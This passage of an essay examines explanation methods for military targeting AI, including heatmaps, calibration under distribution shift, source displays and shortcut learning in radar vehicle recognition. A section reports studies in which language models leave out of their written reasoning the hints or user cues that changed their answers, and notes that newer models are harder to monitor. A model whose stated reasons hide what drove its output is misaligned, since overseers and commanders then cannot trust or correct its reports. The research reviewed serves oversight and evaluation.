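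Computer scientists use the term "adversarial example" for an image altered like this to fool a classifier. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, because the same search produces both. They say the difference between the two lies in meaning. "A crutch instead of a rifle" explains something because people have a concept for that change, but they have no concept for a faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

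Developers can also restrict the search to realistic images. *X-Fake* (2024) describes a way to do this for simulated radar images. An encoder compresses the image into a code, the search alters only the code, and a decoder turns the altered code back into an image. The search looks for a similar image that keeps the target's category and viewing angle but would be more useful for training other models. The difference between the two images shows which details of the simulation look false. This helps developers judge their training data, but it doesn't explain to an operator why the system classified an object as a tank.

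A generator of realistic images trained on the same photographs as the classifier may also have learned to associate fighters with damaged walls. Its civilian version of the dusk scene might then both remove the rifle and repair the wall, and the tester would not learn which change affected the classification.

The operator mainly wants to see how the score changes when the same figure is holding a crutch. If the score stays at 0.9, the classifier isn't distinguishing crutches from rifles in this scene, and the operator has a good reason to refuse. If it falls to 0.2, the classifier can recognise a clearly drawn crutch, but the real object could still be a crutch that it misread.

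### Similar examples and prototypes

Software can also explain an output by showing training images that resemble the new one. The later layers of a classifier turn each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The software finds the training images whose lists are closest to the new image's list, using

distance = √Σ (a_i − b_i)²

where a_i and b_i are the i-th numbers in the two lists. In the dusk case, the screen might show five photographs of men with rifles, all labelled "fighter". An analyst can look at five photographs in a few seconds, and might notice that one label is plainly wrong or that all five men are standing in front of ruined walls. But the distance combines everything into one figure, so the analyst can't tell whether the images matched because of the rifles or because of the walls. Someone who already expects a rifle will probably credit the rifles.

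The most similar photographs also aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the score of 0.9 most. To measure a photograph's influence directly, a tester would remove it from the training set, retrain the network and see how much the score changed. Testing all 50,000 photographs this way would take 50,000 rounds of training. Practical methods instead estimate the influence from gradients, but the estimates can be poor for large networks.

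A prototype network uses the comparison to make the decision. It stores patches of training images, scores how strongly each one appears in the new image, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If a stored rifle barrel matches at 0.9 with a weight of 2, and a stored patch of rubble matches at 0.8 with a weight of 1.5, they add 1.8 and 1.2 to the "fighter" score. This sum is the network's actual calculation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The match scores are less transparent. The neural network that produces them may match two patches because of lighting or video compression, while the operator, who sees a rifle barrel beside a dark line, assumes that the shape made the match.

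### Models built to be readable

Some developers avoid explaining a black box by building a model that people can read. One design first scores a list of named concepts and then combines them with a simple formula. For the dusk case, the formula might be

raw score = −1.0 + 3.5 × rifle + 0.4 × damaged wall

If the first stage gives "rifle" 0.8 and "damaged wall" 1.0, the raw score is 2.2, which converts to a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) ≈ 0.90. An analyst who believes the object is a crutch can set "rifle" to zero, which lowers the raw score to −0.6 and the confidence to 0.35. The analyst can therefore correct the system using information the system didn't have, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

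However, the formula does not explain the 0.8. An ordinary neural network produced that number, and if most rifles in its training images appeared beside damaged walls, the wall may have raised the "rifle" score too. The analyst would then see a small weight on "damaged wall" and wrongly conclude that the wall hardly mattered. Someone also has to choose and label the concepts in advance. That is feasible for "rifle" but much harder for "taking a direct part in hostilities", which depends on what the person is doing and why.

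Testers can also look for concepts inside an ordinary classifier. They collect images with and without rifles, record the network's internal numbers for each image, and train a small second model, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the image contains a rifle. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain information about rifles, but the classifier may not use that information for its output. The probe can also learn the wrong concept if, for instance, all the rifle images come from one town.

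Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, argue for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to stated facts. They expect the combination to be easier to interpret than a neural network alone. A reviewer could read a rule such as "recommend no attack if the building is on the no-strike list" and check whether the program followed it. But if a neural network supplies a fact such as "this person is carrying a rifle", the reviewer could follow only the reasoning after that point, and still could not see how the network identified the rifle.

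### Confidence and warnings about unfamiliar images

Developers can often improve calibration without changing the rest of the classifier. They run it on labelled images kept out of training and compare its confidence with how often it was right. If labels given 0.90 confidence were right only 75% of the time, they can divide all raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidences. In the dusk case, dividing by 2 shrinks the gap from 2.2 to 1.1 and lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. The confidence then matches accuracy more closely on images like those used to choose the constant, but the adjustment doesn't change which label comes first or help the operator tell correct flags from wrong ones.

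Two outputs with nearly the same confidence can also rest on very different evidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives examples from a classifier that sorts short spoken requests. The classifier made one decision with a probability of 0.997, and a single Portuguese word accounted for 0.995 of that. It made another with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word did not change the decision. Classifiers B and C, which both score the dusk scene 0.90, differ in a similar way.

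Distribution shift can break calibration even when the classifier recognises people as well as it ever did. Suppose half the people in the calibration images were fighters, and outputs at 0.9 were right 90% of the time. The odds at that score were 9 to 1. In a new town, one person in twenty is a fighter, so the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If fighters and civilians in the new town still produce each score as often as before, the correct odds for someone who scores 0.9 are

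9 × (1/19) ≈ 0.47, or a probability of about 0.32

The screen still shows 0.9, but about 68 of every 100 people with that score are not fighters. Developers could correct the score if they knew the share of fighters in the new town, but an army entering it usually doesn't know that.

If a model has learned to use damaged walls as a shortcut for identifying fighters, it will raise everyone's "fighter" score in a town where everybody lives beside such walls. The confidence formula can't correct this, because it only compares the listed categories and makes their results add up to one. If the only categories are "fighter" and "civilian", even a goat will get a confidence of at least 0.5 for one of them. Strange images can also produce higher confidence than familiar ones. Many networks are built from functions made of straight-line segments, so their raw scores can keep growing as an image moves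 further from the training data. If the gap between the two raw scores doubles from 2.2 to 4.4, the confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

For this reason, some systems add a separate warning that an input is unlike the training data. One method measures the input's distance to the nearest training images, using the same lists of numbers as the search for similar examples, and warns when that distance exceeds a threshold. Another trains several networks from different random starting points and compares their answers. If five networks give scores between 0.85 and 0.95, that suggests a familiar case, while scores scattered from 0.2 to 0.97 suggest that the training data didn't determine the answer.

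Neither method reliably catches a shortcut. Five networks trained on the same photographs may all have learned to use the wall, and would then agree on the same wrong answer. A photograph of a civilian beside a damaged wall may also closely resemble the thousands of training photographs of fighters there. If the detector's threshold is set so that it gives a warning on 5% of ordinary images, it will interrupt operators 50 times in every thousand such images, and they may start dismissing its warnings. Still, a warning at the right moment gives the operator a specific reason to distrust the 0.9 and ask for a second drone pass.

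### Showing the sources

A display of provenance covers the evidence behind a recommendation instead of the workings of the model. To produce one, the software has to attach a source, a time and a record of checks to each piece of information when it arrives, and keep them attached as it merges the pieces. For the dusk case, the screen might show this:

| Evidence | Source | Age | Last check by a person |
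|---|---|---|---|
| Long object, person walking | Drone video | 20 seconds | None |
| Phone call mentioning the building | Intercept, machine translation | 3 hours | None |
| Armed group uses the building | One informant | 11 weeks | 10 weeks ago |

An operator doesn't need to understand neural networks to see the problems here. Nobody has checked the translation, and the claim about the building is nearly three months old. The operator can ask a linguist to listen to the call or ask whether anyone has seen the armed group since. An Israeli experiment, discussed later, gave participants broadly similar source data.

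Preece and colleagues imagine a case in which a second source of data, rather than a better explanation of the first, corrects a system's mistake. Software watching a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then retrieves audio of rhythmic chanting from the same place, and a person with local knowledge recognises a harmless dance. A perfectly faithful heatmap of the video would have correctly explained the false alarm by highlighting the dancers' sudden movements, which caused it.

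They propose combining three layers of explanation so that each person can open the one they need. The first traces the output to the model's internal states, the second justifies the inference in terms people understand, and the third assures them that the system considered alternatives, such as a dance instead of a fight. A source list could support the second and third layers, but it can't replace the first. The table above doesn't show how much each item affected the score. The informant's report may have determined almost all of it or none of it. Two items can also look independent when both come from the same informant.

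### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can turn such a table into a paragraph for the commander, for example "Assessed as a fighter: carrying a rifle near a building used by an armed group." Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Training rewards a model for producing good text, which does not guarantee that the text describes what determined the output. Both kinds of text are easy to read, though, and readers naturally take them as the grounds for the answer.

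Researchers test this by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. When the model switches to the hinted option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The kind of model and its training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

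The commander may be worse off than these figures suggest, because he or she usually reads only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, by a keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An armed force that wants to investigate such a recommendation should therefore store the reasoning as well as the final answer.

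A model that summarises intelligence gets most of its information from documents and databases. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation much closer to this one. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool the model had supposedly called, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history. The answers followed the user's leaning about half the time.

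Every model recorded its decision to tailor the answer less often when the evidence came through a tool, and also when it was raw material. The share of all answers that followed the leaning without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed largely because the models left out the decision more often for user messages. A military developer therefore can't assume that telling a model to cite its sources will fix these omissions.

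The experiment concerned political and ethical preferences, not target identification, so its percentages may not carry over. But a similar problem could arise in the dusk case. Suppose the model can search the commander's messages and finds several in which the commander calls the building a militia base. If those messages influence the assessment and the summary doesn't mention them, the commander will mistake their own opinion for independent evidence.

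*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to measuring faithfulness this way. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a text can mention a hint that had no influence on the reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating the percentages as a complete measure of faithfulness. It is less reassuring to an operator, who needs to know about the commander's messages even if every sentence in the summary reflects something the model used.

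Reviewers can test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a model reports how much each factor influenced its answer, and a checker replaces factors one at a time to see whether the answer flips. If a model gives the building an influence of 0.1, a reviewer could replace it with a bakery, a clinic and other buildings in 20 versions of the file. If the assessment changes in 12 of them, 0.1 was far too low.

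Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a related test on film and biography questions. Models often rejected a candidate because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the fact. When a fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no significant effect. In another run, even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. So a change of answer after an edit doesn't prove that the stated reason mattered, and testers need irrelevant edits for comparison.

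Fluent expert language is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that explanations containing recognisable chess themes were not reliably more accurate, and that an explanation could support the model's move without favouring the correct one. A program can at least check a chess move, whereas there is no quick way to check a paragraph about hostile intent and patterns of life that may sound just as professional.

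### Reading the model's internal activity

If written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can look at the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, known as activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to translate them. The first turns an activation h into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small rebuilding error, and the researchers report

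fraction explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The pairs they evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked them in other ways. In one test, the descriptions suggested that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description so that it referred to "mouse" instead, converted the edited description back into activations and inserted them into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

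In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method supported this account. Ignoring the calculator was harmless here, but in a targeting case, an investigator would want to know whether a model had decided on "fighter" before a sensor reading came in and then ignored the reading.

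Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were more often right than details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring points in the text were also more often true. The researchers therefore advise reading for themes and checking hypotheses by other means. That suits an audit lasting weeks, but a decision about one person may depend entirely on a detail, and "something about weapons" would fit a rifle, a toy gun or a conversation about the war.

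By the end of 2026, some leading research teams had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring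 techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could degrade.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about understanding the parts of a network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they report that individual neurons in language models can be described concisely and that people can predict when a neuron will respond. If that holds for the models armies use, reviewers could have a more stable vocabulary for what a network detects.

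All of these studies of internal activity examined language models, and none tested a network that recognises military targets. Probes can also work on an image classifier, because it has activations too. The text-producing method is harder to transfer, because both of its translators start as copies of the language model under study, and a classifier that only outputs "fighter" or "civilian" can't generate text. The method would suit a system in which a language model combines video, intercepts and reports better. The reviewer would still need access to the model's activations, and wouldn't have it if the supplier provided only the model's answers.

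## Tests of target recognition trained on narrow data

Researchers have also tried explanation methods on networks that recognise military vehicles, mostly in radar images. They can check these explanations more reliably by hiding the vehicle in the images and counting how often a network still identifies it correctly.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic recognition system to a three-stage design from 1993, in which software discards ground that obviously contains no target, separates real targets from false alarms, and then names the type of vehicle.

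A radar image looks little like a photograph. Surfaces and corners that face the radar appear as bright points, the strip behind a vehicle that no pulse reaches is dark, and the surrounding ground is a grainy grey that engineers call clutter. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues write in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person can't tell one target from another in these images. An operator without special training who receives a heatmap over a radar image can see where the colour falls but can't check the system's label against the image.

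### Ten vehicles on grass

The usual test collection is MSTAR, a set of radar images that the American defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory gathered in the 1990s. It shows ten vehicles, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer, parked on grass. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on this collection.

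Training and test images of a given vehicle share much the same grassy ground, so a network can score well by recognising the ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits researchers with demonstrating this in 2004 and 2005.

Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building a larger collection to replace MSTAR. They used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, from four angles above the horizon. The collection has 97,375 images, each in two formats.

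### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya tested this by training ConvNeXt, a modern image network, separately on several versions of the same images. One version kept the whole image, another covered the vehicle with a black square, and a third kept only the contents of a square around the vehicle. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image, and each figure below is an average over three training runs.

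| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle masked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Only the square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A network trained and tested only on a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, with a black square covering the vehicle, identified the right vehicle in 73.3% of the MSTAR images. On ATRNet-STAR it was right 63.3% of the time, 25 times the rate for guessing. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR sit off-centre, so the position of the black square could have helped identify them, but a network given only that position was right 5.2% of the time.

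A model can identify a make of car from bare ground, probably in part because the standard ATRNet-STAR test splits its images at random. One image of a parked car can end up in the training set and another, taken from nearly the same direction, in the test set, with the same ground in both.

Because Shaya trained a fresh network on the masked images, the 73.3% measures how much the ground reveals about the target, not how much an ordinary network, trained on whole images, uses the ground. The vehicle alone was enough for 98.5%, so an ordinary network could in principle have ignored the ground.

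A tester has to hide parts of the image from an ordinary network after training to find out which parts it uses. Belloni and colleagues tested an older network design this way on MSTAR. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when they blacked out the vehicle and to 33% when they blacked out the ground, so this network needed both. Some of the fall may come from the blacking out itself, as with LIME's grey patches.

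Accuracy also varied widely between vehicles, which the averages don't show. The network recognised the ZSU-23-4, an anti-aircraft gun, 99% of the time with only the vehicle visible. It recognised the BRDM-2, an armoured scout car, 88% of the time with the vehicle hidden and 9% with the ground hidden. The truck scored 97% with the vehicle hidden, though Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may answer "truck" when it is unsure. Someone who knew only that the classifier was 98% accurate could not tell that it recognised some vehicles by their bodies and others largely by their surroundings.

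### On new ground

Shaya next trained networks on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them in the city, the factory and the woodland. Networks given the whole image were 96.8% accurate on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% accurate in the new scenes. Networks given only the square around the vehicle were 30.8% accurate in the new scenes. Including the ground beyond the square had improved accuracy in familiar scenes but reduced it in new ones.

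The 8-point gain is good evidence that the shortcut does harm, but it is small compared with the 74-point loss. The vehicle-only networks fell almost as far, from 94.7% to 30.8%. Vehicles themselves look different in cluttered places. Liu and colleagues describe buildings whose radar shadows cover part of a vehicle and trees whose echoes overlap it. The square given to these networks was also 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of their input was still ground or shadow.

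A heatmap centred on the target can come from a network that is often wrong. A faithful heatmap of the vehicle-only network has to fall inside the square, because the network receives no image data from outside it, but that network was wrong about 69% of the time in new scenes.

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection before anyone adapts it to a particular task. One such model, SARATR-X, could still classify most targets with the vehicle masked out, despite a popular hope that foundation models will learn to recognise the object itself. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Shaya adapted it to both collections and repeated the tests. On the masked images, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, which had learned from ordinary photographs. The two models scored almost the same on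 whole images, so the usual accuracy figure did not reveal the difference.

SARATR-X did no better in new scenes, where it scored 16.8% on whole images. Shaya suggests that training a network to fill in missing pieces of radar images may teach it a lot about terrain, but hasn't tested this. The ranking of the two networks in new scenes is uncertain, since Liu and colleagues found the reverse order with different training settings (19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt). Neither score would be acceptable in a targeting system.

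### What the heatmaps had shown

Well before these experiments, explanation methods had indicated that networks relied on the ground around the vehicle. Shaya recounts a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on ground clutter for six of the ten vehicles. Li and colleagues later computed Shapley values for eight networks. The ground accounted for more than a quarter of the contribution in every network, and about half in a small version of ConvNeXt. That network classified 98% of the test images correctly, although the vehicle contributed only 27%.

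Li and colleagues also found part of the cause. They measured how much each vehicle stood out from the ground, in decibels:

contrast = 20 × log₁₀ (average brightness of vehicle / average brightness of ground)

If the vehicle averages 120 and the ground 30, the contrast is 20 × log₁₀ 4, or about 12 decibels. Typical contrast differed between vehicles but was much the same for each vehicle in the training and test images, so a network could use it as a clue to which vehicle was shown. When the researchers rescaled the ground to even out the contrasts, the networks relied on the ground less. The larger networks still used the ground's texture, which rescaling does not change.

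Attribution found a real fault, but it has also led to the opposite conclusion on the same collection. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), in *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, applied all three methods to a network trained on MSTAR and concluded that it classified by the target alone and that clutter "plays no role". Each team may be right about its own network. Shaya's experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that the ground holds enough information to be worth using. Hiding or replacing the ground in images given to Panati and colleagues' network would test their conclusion directly.

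Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a similar instability when they ran nine attribution methods on six neural networks that recognise targets in radar images. They report in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* that measured faithfulness depended on both the method and the network. With most methods, the maps for one small network were among the less faithful, but with another method they were much more faithful. They warn against judging maps by eye, partly because a network can produce much the same map for two similar images when it gets one right and the other wrong.

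Researchers still commonly judge heatmaps by eye, which can favour one that covers the target over one that shows what the network used. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a heatmap method for radar images of ships and aircraft. They compared it with five others on 14 images and preferred it because its colour covered the targets more completely. They treated Grad-CAM's highlighting of the background in some images as a defect, probably caused by the way radar forms an image. They may be right, but Grad-CAM may also have correctly shown that the network used the background.

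The new method multiplies the map by the radar image. Suppose a patch of ground has a brightness of 0.1 and an importance of 0.9, while a patch of the ship has a brightness of 0.9 and an importance of 0.2. The products are 0.09 and 0.18, so the ship gets the stronger colour although the network relied more on the ground. Because ships and aircraft are usually bright in radar images, a map made this way will tend to highlight them whatever the network has learned. A tester looking for a shortcut would do better with the map before multiplication, even though it looks worse.

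An operator with one MSTAR image, one label and one Grad-CAM map would have reason to be suspicious if the map highlighted the grass around a scout car. But highlighted ground isn't always a sign of a shortcut. Belloni and colleagues point out that radar pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground, which leaves information about the vehicle's height in the area around it. The operator can't tell whether the model used this information or memorised the grass. A contrast of 12 decibels would also mean nothing to an operator who didn't know the typical contrasts of the other nine vehicles, and finding those takes many labelled images.

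Belloni and colleagues used many images to get round this. They turned the vehicles to face the same way, slid a small black square across all the images of one vehicle type, and recorded the share that the network still classified correctly at each position. For several vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret or cab. For the scout car and one of the personnel carriers, covering part of the vehicle reduced accuracy less than covering the ground. The resulting map is easy to interpret, but making it requires the correct labels, which an operator making a decision doesn't have.

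### A new viewing angle

In December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reported on a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson had just described in public. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives a fuller account. The Air Force gave an experimental target recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then switched to another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

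If that means an average confidence of 0.9, about 75 of every 100 outputs were wrong, rather than the ten that this confidence would imply. Simpson blamed the training data. The evidence is thin because it comes from a general's remarks, with no count of images, and because the number of missiles changed along with the angle. The case is useful history because controlled tests have since produced accuracy losses of the same size.

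The same vehicle can produce quite different radar images depending on how steeply the radar looks down at it. If a turret is 2 metres above flat ground, its shadow is 2 / tan 15° ≈ 7.5 metres long when the radar looks down at 15 degrees, but only 1.2 metres long at 60 degrees. The turret also reflects the pulse before the ground beneath it does, so its image shifts towards the radar by 2 × tan 15° ≈ 0.5 metres at 15 degrees and 3.5 metres at 60 degrees.

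Shaya measured how much accuracy fell at unfamiliar angles on ATRNet-STAR by training networks at some of the four angles and testing them at the others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Results varied widely even for the same 15-degree difference. A network trained at 30 degrees got 71% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees got only 42% at 60 degrees. Spreading the same 230 images over two or three angles didn't help. More images at every angle might have helped, but Shaya didn't test that.

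Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence when classifying parked aircraft in satellite radar images. In *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, they report that the geometry of the acquisition mattered more for generalisation than the shape of the aircraft. One of the four main aircraft types in their dataset appeared at only one of the five airports, so a network might learn to recognise the airport instead of the aircraft.

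### A vehicle missing from the library

Armies are likely to have images of most vehicles from most angles, with gaps for the vehicles they seldom see. Shaya simulated this by training networks on images of all 40 vehicle types at 15 degrees but only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then testing at 60 degrees. Adding the 60-degree images of those 30 types made the networks worse at recognizing the other ten. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the networks were trained without 60-degree images of any type.

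The likely reason is another shortcut. If only 30 vehicle types appear at the steep angle during training, a network can learn that a steep view means one of those 30. The network mislabeled 89.5% of the images of the missing types as types it knew at that angle. It correctly identified 68.6% of the images of familiar types, so it would have seemed fairly competent to a user. At a gap of 15 degrees the effect nearly disappeared, and accuracy was 68.6% for the missing types and 71.0% for the familiar ones.

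Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results give label counts without confidence scores, so the Air Force case is better evidence of confident errors. A wrong label is still serious, even without high confidence, when the type missing from the training data is a civilian vehicle and the system labels it as a military target it was trained on.

An explanation can't make up for a missing category, however faithful it is to the model. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize only tanks, bulldozers and army trucks, and the radar picks up a civilian water tanker. The raw scores might be 0.0 for "tank", 0.5 for "bulldozer" and 3.0 for "army truck", which convert to a confidence of about 0.88 in "army truck". There is no score for "water tanker" because the classifier wasn't trained on that category. A heatmap for "army truck" shows which parts of the image raised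 that score, and these may well be the cab and the long body. The heatmap would be correct about the score and look convincing. A counterfactual search can find a change that turns "army truck" into "bulldozer", but it can't return a category the classifier doesn't have. A search for similar training images will return army trucks, and an analyst might notice that they differ from the new image, though few people could do that with radar images.

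The same applies to a condition missing from the training data. The explanation describes how the network processed a steep view using what it had learned from shallow ones. But the operator needs to know that the training data included no images of this vehicle from this angle. This provenance information is in the training data inventory, and someone has to add it to the screen separately.

### What helps, and by how much

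The simplest remedy is to train on images with the ground masked out, which has the 8-point effect already described. But masking lowers accuracy on the ordinary tests, from 99.1% to 98.5% on MSTAR and from 90.8% to 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR, so a supplier competing on those scores has a reason not to do it.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, HDANet, a network also trained to outline the vehicle, scored 33.6% in new scenes, while the other networks that used the same kind of image scored between 12.9% and 21.6%. The gap was larger in woodland, where HDANet scored 27.6% and the next best of them scored 6.8%. On the ordinary test, however, HDANet scored 89.1% and SARATR-X came first with 96.4%. An army that chose by that test would have bought SARATR-X, which scored 19.5% in new scenes. Outlining vehicles by hand takes a lot of work, and *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with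 Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes a network meant to separate vehicle from ground without hand-drawn outlines.

Another approach is to vary the terrain around the vehicles. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, cut vehicles out of MSTAR images and pasted them onto other terrain from the same collection, such as roads, trees and car parks. Networks trained on the original images did noticeably worse when the terrain changed, scoring 50% to 60% by Shaya's account, while those trained on varied terrain coped with the change. Pasting doesn't reproduce all of real terrain's effects on a vehicle's echo, so the benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory.

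Geng and colleagues also found a more ordinary shortcut. In the ready-made MSTAR pictures that many researchers download, the ground around the scout car at one angle is much brighter than the ground around a howitzer. They noticed this by comparing pictures of different vehicles side by side, which requires no explanation software. A network trained on the ready-made pictures scored 97.2%, but only 65.3% on versions with balanced contrast. Training on balanced images gave 88.5%. Balancing changes the vehicle as well as the ground, so the drop to 65.3% doesn't measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

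When a vehicle type is missing from the training data, the practical remedies let the system decline to identify it. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, a 2023 study, uses a separate classifier to flag unknown types. A measure based on LIME, the explanation method, then improves the next version of the system by helping to choose which old images to include when the network retrains.

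Shaya proposes a rule that needs no new network. The radar angle is always available, so the system can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. It has to check every candidate because, in the experiment, the network usually mislabeled a vehicle that had no library images at that angle as one that did, so checking only the named vehicle would find no gap. But checking all 40 vehicles would send every image taken at 60 degrees to an analyst, including the many the network got right. The rule also can't help with a vehicle that isn't in the library. Shaya hasn't tested the rule.

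Reviewers could benefit most from Shaya's other recommendation, to publish the background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure, along with the gap to the nearest training angle. The two scores require two extra training runs. Publishing them doesn't improve the classifier, but a reviewer who sees a background-only score of 63.3% knows to ask for a test on new ground. A reviewer without the training data can't repeat those runs and would have to use Belloni and colleagues' method of hiding parts of test images, which requires only the finished classifier.

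None of these tests measures whether a network can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. Liu and colleagues combined MSTAR's military vehicles with ATRNet-STAR's civilian ones in a test with 50 types, on which the best network scored 85.2%. But the military images were all taken on grass in the United States in the 1990s, and the civilian images all come from a newer, sharper radar in China, so a network could separate the two groups from these differences alone. Neither collection has labels for people, and a truck's type doesn't show whether the people inside are fighters.

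## Recognising people who may not be attacked

Whether the law allows an attack on a person depends on what they are doing, what they intend and what is happening around them, all of which can change within seconds. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands may stop being a lawful target within a few frames of video. A T-72 tank, by contrast, is still a T-72 after its crew abandons it. If two people disagree about which vehicle an image shows, they can look up what was parked there, but there is usually no such record of a person's status.

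*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the common objection that autonomous weapons can't pick up the subtle cues separating civilians from combatants, or active combatants from those who are surrendering, unconscious, wounded or sick. Decision-support systems face the same difficulty when they label a person a "fighter". Most of the systems researchers have built solve an easier problem, such as finding a rifle, a red cross or a raised arm in an image.

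### Labels that people dispute

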